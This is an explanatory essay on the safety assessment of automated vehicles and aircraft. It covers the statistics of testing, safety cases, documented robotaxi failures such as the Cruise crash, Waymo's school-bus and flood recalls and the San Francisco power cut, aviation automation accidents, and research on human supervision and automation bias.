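She is fairly sure after 100 million miles instead of 275 million, but much of her confidence comes from what she assumed at the start. If the bad car's rate were 1.2 instead of 3, the same drive would leave a 3.6% chance that she has the bad car.

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on the assumption made before testing. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails once in ten million hours. Ten thousand hours of testing without a failure would barely change her mind, because even a program with that failure rate would pass 99.9% of the time. Her estimate of the average failure rate would remain about one in 100 million hours, ten times the target.

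Engineers can reduce the influence of optimistic guesses by stating only the beliefs they can defend, then using the least favourable assumption consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method, called conservative Bayesian inference, to driverless cars. With 43 deaths on record, roughly the number RAND's test for a 20% improvement would involve, the method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods the paper compares, so including prior knowledge does not always shorten the test.

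### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. The developer lists what could go wrong and shows how the design deals with it. The evidence can come from tests, simulation and mathematical proof. Before releasing a car for driverless service, Waymo uses a safety case to argue that it poses no unreasonable risk. Because the developer doesn't have to wait for crashes, a safety case can cover a new version of the software before anyone has ridden in a car running it.

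Relying on a safety case shifts the uncertainty from the machine to the argument that the machine is safe. Suppose one in every 1,000 convincing safety cases overlooks a fault that causes a catastrophe every 100,000 hours. Even if the other 999 systems never fail, the average is one catastrophe per 100 million hours, so a safety case of this quality cannot support a target of one per billion hours. A formal proof has the same weakness if its specification leaves out a condition the system will meet, such as icy roads.

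A record and a safety case are more useful together. If the safety case implies 30 injury crashes in the next 50 million miles and the cars have 60, something in it is wrong, and its claims about deaths deserve less trust. If the cars have 30, its claims about deaths have passed only an indirect test. Safe Autonomy's *The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times safer* (2023), a post on Koopman's blog, suggests leaving room for such errors. A team that aims for a car 100 times safer than people can be wrong by a factor of ten and still have one ten times safer. This margin is sensible, but it would not be enough if an overlooked fault were 1,000 times worse than expected.

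### Which averages are testable

At about 200 million miles a year, Waymo can test some claims almost at once and others only over many years. The table gives the minimum for each, assuming that no crash of that kind happens during the test:

| Claim | Miles needed | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|
| No more injury crashes than people | 0.8 million | less than 2 days |
| No more serious-injury crashes | 14 million | 26 days |
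| No more fatal crashes | 158 million | about 9 months |
| A tenth as many fatal crashes | 1.6 billion | about 8 years |

Regulators can therefore demand direct evidence on injuries for each new version and each large city, and on serious injuries across the whole fleet, though gathering enough evidence on serious injuries in a small city might take years. It is becoming possible to test whether a large fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers, but only by combining data from many software versions. The tenfold reduction in deaths that Families for Safe Streets wants before full deployment can't be tested as soon, because that would take eight years without a fatal crash, and a single one would add nearly five more.

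A company could gather evidence faster by running more cars, but extra cars would add little evidence about disasters that strike the whole fleet at once. In one year, ten thousand cars running the same software provide ten thousand car-years of evidence about ordinary crashes, but only one year of evidence about whether a bad update will disable them all.

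## New kinds of failure and failures shared by a whole fleet

Automation removes the errors drivers make when they drink, text or fall asleep, and Waymo's driverless cars have had 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than human drivers. A common objection is that automation also adds strange errors. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes a version of this objection in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She points out that when NHTSA attributed 94% of crashes to drivers, a figure supporters of driverless cars often cite, it meant only that a driver's error was the last event in the chain. She argues that removing the driver moves human error to the start of the chain, where programmers make mistakes in the code, and that these mistakes are harder to deal with because they are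 latent failures.

One of her examples is a Cruise robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. A tired driver might also hit a bus, but the robotaxi did so because its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected laser readings that gave its correct position.

Part of the essay is out of date. Cummings wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but the later IIHS study found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven ones. Her main point still holds despite the better crash rates, because a machine can make fewer mistakes than people and still make some that don't show up in crash counts.

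### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk. The robotaxi, at about 5.5 mph, predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating. |
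| −5.3 | She leaves its lane. It has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at once would avoid her. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software records a side impact. |
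| 1.8 | It stops for a twentieth of a second, then starts to pull over with her underneath. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet. |

The car's fallback was to pull over, which suits a minor collision in traffic. Cruise's investigators accepted that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if the software had not detected a slipping wheel and stopped it. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets encouraged designers to make the cars clear the lane quickly, in which case that criticism contributed to a more serious failure.

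A crash average would have counted one injury crash whether or not the car had stayed still, because the first impact had already injured her.

Counting serious injuries would also have been a slow way to find the fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.7 million miles, so at the higher estimated rate, this fault alone could have caused nearly half as many such crashes per mile as human drivers have from all causes. But Cruise had driven only about five million miles without a driver. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so the company would probably have seen none. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed a later inquiry, reports that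 of 1,113 reported conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, only five involved a collision, three of them with injuries. Engineers could have found the fault much sooner by testing what the car did with a dummy underneath it.

It is less clear how much it should matter that no reasonable person would have made this mistake. To show how vulnerable the industry is to public opinion, Koopman imagines robotaxis that cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 40, but the remaining deaths are horrific and would look malicious if a person had caused them. Rejecting those cars would mean letting 39,960 more people die each year because of how the other 40 would die, which is very hard to justify morally.

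Strange errors matter more as evidence that software can drive well in ordinary conditions and may still fail at things we take for granted in people. An examiner who watches a teenager drive well for half an hour can assume that she would also stop if she ran somebody over. Software makers can't safely assume this about their product, so they have to test for things that nobody would think of testing in a person.

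### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October after seeing a media report, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) for the inquiry lists no crashes.

Waymo traced the behaviour to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company said that a software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the way.

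Waymo sent a repair to the fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then Austin's school district had also been complaining. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district documented 19 illegal passes, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when students were getting on and off buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

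The next well-documented case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), counts five other vehicles that passed the bus, and there was no crash.

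Cummings's argument has to be amended for this case, because the software correctly stopped the car and an operator mistakenly told it to continue. Because the car was automated, the operator was more than 1,000 miles away and could judge the scene only through the car's equipment.

None of this would have shown up in a crash average, because the violations caused no crashes. Even a comparison of violations might have favoured the cars. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's schools reported thousands of drivers passing stopped buses that school year, and officials attributed the vast majority of cases to people. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for buses. A defender of the average could fairly ask why regulators pursued the company over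 a few dozen cases.

The best reason for regulators to act on Waymo's violations is that an engineer could remove the causes. Thousands of drivers pass stopped buses because they are impatient, distracted or ignorant of the law, and no single correction would reach them all. A fault in Waymo's software would make one car after another pass stopped buses until somebody fixed it. Regulators can therefore prevent more violations by acting on that fault than by fining one driver, even if the cars already do better than people.

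### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the flood washed it into Salado Creek. Traffic Technology Today reported that searchers found it downstream four days later.

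The sensors detected the floodwater, but the software's response was faulty. On faster roads, it could slow the car without stopping it. Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the affected systems date back to March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for up to four years.

A car that detects deep water and enters anyway makes much the same mistake as a human driver who thinks she can get through. More than half of the people who drown in American floods do so after someone drives into the water, so the objection that automation adds unfamiliar failures is weaker here than in the Cruise case.

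A crash average would have given almost no warning, because nobody was in the car and most of Waymo's miles are on dry roads. Averaged over all those miles, the risk of drowning was tiny, but a passenger in that car would have faced a serious risk. The FAA's limits on specific risk address this kind of difference on aircraft. A robotaxi regulator could address it by testing only whether the car stops before deep water, without estimating how often it will encounter any.

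### Blocked emergency crews

In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency refused to treat these as "edge cases", the industry's term for rare and extreme situations, because emergencies are an ordinary part of city traffic.

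San Francisco's records for 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit much of the city, show how a stationary car can do harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives these times for one ambulance:

1. At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent it to an address near Natoma and 7th streets. A disabled Waymo stopped it on the way.
2. At 5:28, staff called Waymo's hotline and asked the company to move the car.
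3. At 5:55, they called again to find out when a Waymo team would arrive.
4. The ambulance reached the address 40 minutes late.

That same evening, another Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire engine tried to reach a burning building. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

These cars hit nothing, so if the patient had died while waiting, the death would not have appeared in a robotaxi crash count and the company's safety average would have stayed the same. Minutes of delay per thousand emergency calls would be a better measure, but a city cannot easily calculate it because dispatchers record what they need to handle the emergency and leave out what a researcher would need to trace the causes of a delay. Waymo voluntarily released its total number of stoppages for that day but treats the details as confidential.

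Human drivers also block ambulances, and according to NHTSA's letter, they risk fines or even jail for it. But a firefighter can usually shout at a driver to move. With a driverless car, San Francisco's crews first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and may finally have to move it themselves.

The letter names no company and sets no performance standard, as lawyers at Holland & Knight point out on Mondaq (2026). By contrast, the bill Kevin Mullin introduced that month would require companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to keep their cars out of an area within two minutes of officials closing it. NHTSA is also planning tests of how driverless cars behave, and its administrator wants the tests to be objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous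 Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### How a power cut stopped hundreds of cars

The blocked ambulance was part of a common-cause failure. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But some cars first sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they could go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

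That is a sensible precaution for one car at one broken light. At about 5 p.m., however, requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and the answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops. The company cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, including congestion from the power cut.

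A shared queue can fail suddenly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 35 arrive each minute, cars seldom wait long. If requests rise by less than half, to 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes, long enough to cause a traffic jam.

Waymo's hotline then became congested too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, spending more than two and a half hours on the line, and one person's call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Some robotaxis also blocked others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that such gridlock may be hard to clear if a company manages each car as though it were independent of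 the rest.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Variance measures how widely results scatter around their average. Suppose a fleet has n vehicles, the harm from each has a variance of σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of the total harm is the sum of the n separate variances, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ways to pair one vehicle with another:

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

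For independent drivers ρ is zero, and the variance is nσ². For a fleet of 3,000 vehicles with a correlation of only 0.01, the part in square brackets is

1 + (2,999 × 0.01) = 30.99,

so the variance is about 31 times that of independent drivers.

A correlation of 0.01 may sound negligible. The table compares two invented fleets of 3,000 cars that differ only in whether their cars get stuck independently. The second fleet has a correlation of exactly 0.01:

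| | Independent cars | Cars with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a car gets stuck, on 99 days in 100 | 1% | 0.9% |
| Chance that a car gets stuck, on the other day | 1% | 10.9% |
| Expected number stuck, on 99 days in 100 | 30 | 27 |
| Expected number stuck, on the other day | 30 | 327 |
| Average per day | 30 | 30 |

If a city can clear 50 stuck cars a day, the fleet whose cars fail independently will have more than that about once in ten years, and the fleet with the shared fault three or four times a year.

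The second fleet causes more harm on average, even though both fleets average 30 stuck cars a day. The 327th stuck car does more harm than the first because, once the tow trucks are all busy and nobody answers the hotline, each further car blocks its street for longer. A company that counts only stuck cars would therefore rate the two fleets equally.

The effect also grows with the fleet. With the same correlation, the variance for 300 cars is about four times what it would be with independent drivers, but for 30,000 cars it is 301 times. A small pilot may therefore go smoothly and reveal little about how a large service will handle an emergency. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, with stricter requirements as fleets grow. After the power cut, Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness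 During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would respond properly to an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage roads and mobile networks and create many more emergency calls.

Human drivers' failures are not fully independent either. An icy morning can affect thousands of drivers at once, and the dark traffic lights delayed them too. But human drivers do not share software or remote staff, so a single fault is much less likely to stop them all. Regulators also grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two had crashed, because the planes shared a design.

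### One repair for every car

Supporters of automation reply that a fleet can also share its corrections. When a human driver survives driving into a flood, her neighbours don't learn from her mistake. Later on the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted where and when its whole fleet could drive, to keep the cars away from faster roads that might flood. No public safety campaign could change the behaviour of 3,791 drivers so quickly. However, the restriction was a hard limit on the operating domain and did not fix the fault, and Waymo was still developing the final repair when it filed the recall in May.

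Cruise's fix for the articulated bus fault is a better example of a complete repair. Cruise installed new software on all the affected cars by 25 March 2023, in the same month as the crash. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, it reported no other collisions from that fault. The error was narrow and involved one type of vehicle, so the engineers could change the software and check it against the same situation.

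The school-bus repair was less successful, since most of the incidents behind NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry happened after Waymo had finished installing it. The January case suggests one reason. The repair corrected software that made a stopped car move out of a bus's way, but it could not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. Cars can pass a stopped bus for several reasons, and a repair installed on every car removes only the cause that engineers have found.

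The original diagnosis may also have been incomplete. Waymo blamed the August 2025 release, but its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which implies that some had done so before. Atlanta's schools were also counting incidents from May, according to *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether the cars had always done this and, if so, why Waymo had not noticed or acted before the public did.

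If the company's account is right, a software update introduced the fault, and updates can spread a fault to every car as efficiently as they deliver a repair. Companies can reduce this danger by sending new software to a few cars first, but a small trial may miss an uncommon fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, when its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a trial on 1% of the fleet, driving 20,000 miles a week, would have taken more than a year to produce one citation. The company would have had to look for violations itself, as it did when its monitoring picked up a case on 22 September that had not led to a citation.

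Gradual release also delays fixes. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus fix across the fleet, and police or school officials were still issuing citations during that time. A faster release would have exposed fewer children to the old fault but left less time to notice a new one.

Waymo's work on freeway construction zones followed a similar course. The company restricted freeway driving, began updating its software on 16 June 2026 and started returning its cars to freeways on 25 June, according to a recall report it filed with NHTSA. By November its cars had entered another construction closure, and California banned them from freeways.

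Waymo said it had received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Excluding the summer, when school buses hardly run, the fleet has probably driven about 75 million miles since then. At the autumn 2025 rate, it would have received around 60 citations over that distance. Some cities may have fewer cameras on their buses than Austin does, and NHTSA has yet to finish its inquiry, but such a large drop is unlikely to be luck. The cars have probably improved a good deal, but the citations did not stop until about March 2026, some six months after the faulty software had spread through the fleet.

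## Whether limits and human supervisors make automated systems safer

A fixed limit stops a machine from doing some things that would have been safe, so it has to prevent enough harm to make up for losing them. Airliners provide the most evidence on whether limits do this. A legal requirement that a person supervise a machine is also a limit, and it too is meant to reduce accidents.

### Airliners with envelope protection

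Airbus's A320, which entered service in 1988, has computers between the pilots' controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail. If a pilot pulls back so hard that the aircraft would stall (lose lift because its wings meet the air at too steep an angle), the software limits how far the nose rises. Airbus classes airliners with this technology as the fourth generation of jets. The third generation has electronic displays and terrain warnings but not computer-controlled flight surfaces.

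| Accidents per million flights, ten-year average to 2025 | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft damaged beyond repair | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Fatal losses of control in flight | 0.06 | 0 |

Over the whole history of the two generations, the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control is 91% lower in the fourth.

Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. It also counts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, so the older group's record includes two crashes that new software helped to cause. If third-generation aircraft made about 140 million flights in the decade, they had about 20 fatal accidents, and leaving out those two would lower their rate only to 0.13 per million flights. Airbus also leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787 in India, which killed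 260 people, because investigators had not established the cause. Including it would raise the fourth generation's rate to a little under 0.05.

Geography could matter more. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019) reports 1.03 fatal accidents per million flights in Africa between 2014 and 2018, compared with 0.07 in Europe. If older aircraft fly more often in dangerous regions, they will have worse records regardless of their software.

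Runway accidents offer a rough way to allow for this, because envelope protection does little to keep an aircraft on the runway. The fourth generation has 60% fewer fatal accidents of this type per flight. If safer regions, better airlines and newer aircraft explain that whole reduction, and reduce fatal losses of control by the same proportion, they would cut 100 such losses to 40. The actual number is nine, so something else prevented about three-quarters of those 40, and envelope protection is the obvious candidate. The estimate could be wrong if, say, training affects one type of accident much more than the other.

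The comparison can't show whether the limit has to be absolute, because the fourth generation also includes Boeing's 777 and 787, whose pilots can override the protection by pulling harder.

### Saving pilots from the ground

The US Air Force's ground-collision system for the F-16 provides more direct evidence, because each rescue leaves a flight recording. Flying into the ground used to account for about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. By 2021 the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Few of them would have recovered without it, because the system intervenes only after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

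The rule that the system must first do no harm also helps to explain its success. If equipment it relies on fails, the system stays inactive, and the pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without it. If it pulls up when it should not, the aircraft climbs away from the ground, which is usually harmless. Software that protects an airliner from a stall is more dangerous when it activates by mistake, because it pushes the nose down.

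### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when the nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated, and ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the drop to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. Three separate units supplied this angle to the flight computers. The fault spread in four steps:

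1. One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. Its processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, as if an altitude were an angle.
2. The flight computers compared the three angles and rejected the first spike. For the next 1.2 seconds they used a stored value instead.
3. Another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, and the computers used it as a valid reading.
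4. To prevent a stall that was not happening, the computers moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, and pushed the nose down.

The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

The aircraft had enough sensors to avoid this. According to the ATSB, the flight computers normally used the average of the first two angles, while the autopilot used the middle of three values. If the three readings are 50, 2 and 2 degrees, the middle value is 2, but the average of the first two is 26. Averaging was safe only if the computers first caught every false reading.

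A rule that bad data from any one unit must never move the elevators would have prevented the accident. Airbus redesigned the software to follow this rule. The new version has no 1.2-second memory, and if one unit's angles become inconsistent, the computers reject its air data for the rest of the flight (ATSB, 2011).

The old design had still met the numerical target. Investigators classed the failure as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and the regulations allow a hazardous failure about once in ten million flight hours. This one had happened once in 28 million hours, although a single event is weak evidence and the true rate could have been as high as one in six million. Reviews, tests and simulations in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw. The same unit had produced similar spikes on the same aircraft in 2006, without affecting the flight controls. Mechanics tested it, found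 no fault and put it back into service.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

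In both crashes, MCAS acted on a false angle of attack. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read about 75 degrees while the right one appeared normal. MCAS then turned the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to lower the nose.

The pilots could turn the stabiliser back with a switch on the control column, but MCAS moved it again five seconds after they released the switch. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so the movements could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators. According to the FAA (2020), an alert that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

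The ban on catastrophic single failures should have ruled out the 737 MAX's single-sensor design. Boeing had classed a false activation as only "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air pilots took longer and that Indonesian investigators found the assumption incorrect. AVweb's *Boeing Confirms 737 MAX Software Changes, Defends Design* reports that Boeing still defended the single sensor after the crashes, arguing that a trained pilot could recover quickly. Because the designers relied on pilots as a second safeguard, a second sensor seemed unnecessary.

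The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit. The crew switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. Boeing was therefore right that recovery was possible, but a safe recovery should not depend on the chance presence of a third pilot.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle gets too high. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. This limit would help even if the sensor comparison failed.

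### When safeguards conflict

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying at the same height towards the same point above Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft with these systems get too close, the systems exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend.

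An air traffic controller also saw the danger and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the plane's collision-avoidance system displayed an instruction to climb. The crew followed the controller and descended, but the Boeing's crew were also descending, as their own system had instructed. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

Either safeguard alone might well have kept the aircraft apart. The controller was handling two workstations by himself that night, and maintenance work had disabled part of his own collision warning system. He could not see what the onboard systems had told the crews, and the rules were not clear enough about which instruction a crew should follow when the controller and the onboard system disagreed. A similar conflict had led to a near miss between two Japan Airlines aircraft in January 2001, which injured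 about 100 people, but international authorities had not yet settled the question. After the Überlingen collision, they stated explicitly that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller says otherwise.

A fallback can also create a new danger. An automated car that stops on a motorway because it can no longer drive safely becomes an obstacle. Suppose a driver approaches it in fog at 27 metres per second (60 mph) and can see 60 metres ahead. She travels about 40 metres in the 1.5 seconds she takes to react. If she then brakes at 7 m/s², she will hit the car at about 21 metres per second (48 mph). If the automated car had kept moving at 13 metres per second instead, she would have slowed to its speed with 25 metres to spare.

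Driving on slowly is better than stopping in the lane only if the car can still detect the road ahead. The UN rule for automated lane-keeping on motorways allows a car to stop in its lane as a last resort, braking gently with its hazard lights on. An empty hard shoulder or the next exit would usually be safer, so a car that can reach one should not stop sooner without a good reason.

In a railway tunnel, stopping a train can similarly be the right response to a fault but the wrong response to a fire. When a lorry caught fire on a Channel Tunnel train in November 1996, the plan was to drive out of the tunnel. But a warning light then indicated a fault that might derail the train, so the driver had to stop in the smoke. All 34 people on board survived.

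### What happens when people supervise

Envelope protection needs good sensor data, so the Airbus A330 was designed to give pilots more direct control when the data were unreliable. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the software switched to a mode without stall protection. The pilots pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

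The aircraft had three airspeed sensors, but that did not protect it from a cause that blocked all three. The Congressional Research Service points out that engineers could have checked the readings against a different kind of measurement, such as ground speed from satellite navigation, adjusted for the expected wind.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts they cannot work out how to automate. Operators who seldom control the process by hand get worse at it, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, might require the most spending on operator training.

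Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor a reliable machine for long. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and over 25% in each half-hour after that.

Human supervisors miss more failures when they trust the machine. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. Participants caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

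Making drivers watch the road does not ensure that they will intervene when automation fails. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car on a test track. The car steered and braked well for about half an hour, then failed to avoid an obstacle. Although the drivers had received reminders to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel, 28% of them crashed. Many had seen the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it.

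A better machine may therefore bring less benefit than its designers expect. Suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its supervisor catches 95, leaving five. An improved version makes only ten, but the supervisor now trusts it and catches half, which also leaves five.

Experts make these mistakes too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong.

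Evidence on the loss of skill is more mixed. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The doctors may have fallen out of practice, but the clinics did not assign patients at random, and other things may have changed.

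Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures, which hand-flying practice alone would not have fixed.

A supervisor can also introduce an error, as when a remote assistant sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus. Supervision can still be useful, and it works better when the supervisor has something to do and enough time to do it. Airlines have long arranged this by giving two pilots different tasks and having each check the other.

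### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. They want to reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights, which often carry three or four. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research institutes to find out whether having one pilot at the controls could be as safe as having two.

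Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, published in June 2025, starts from a description of how two pilots handle flying, navigation, communication and emergencies. It then examines the same situations with one pilot asleep. The report draws on published research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators with solo periods of up to two and a half hours.

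They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety, and identified five main problems:

- **Incapacity.** In an earlier simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was subtly incapacitated. Available sensors are less reliable than a colleague. If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes, they would discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes on average, and a cargo flight has no cabin crew.
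- **Fatigue.** In the A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Grogginess after waking.** This can last up to 35 minutes. Most pilots in one experiment found it hard to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time.
- **Cross-checks.** One pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.
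- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits, which is less than the longest solo period.

Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Airlines may already let one pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes, so flying alone for short periods is not new.

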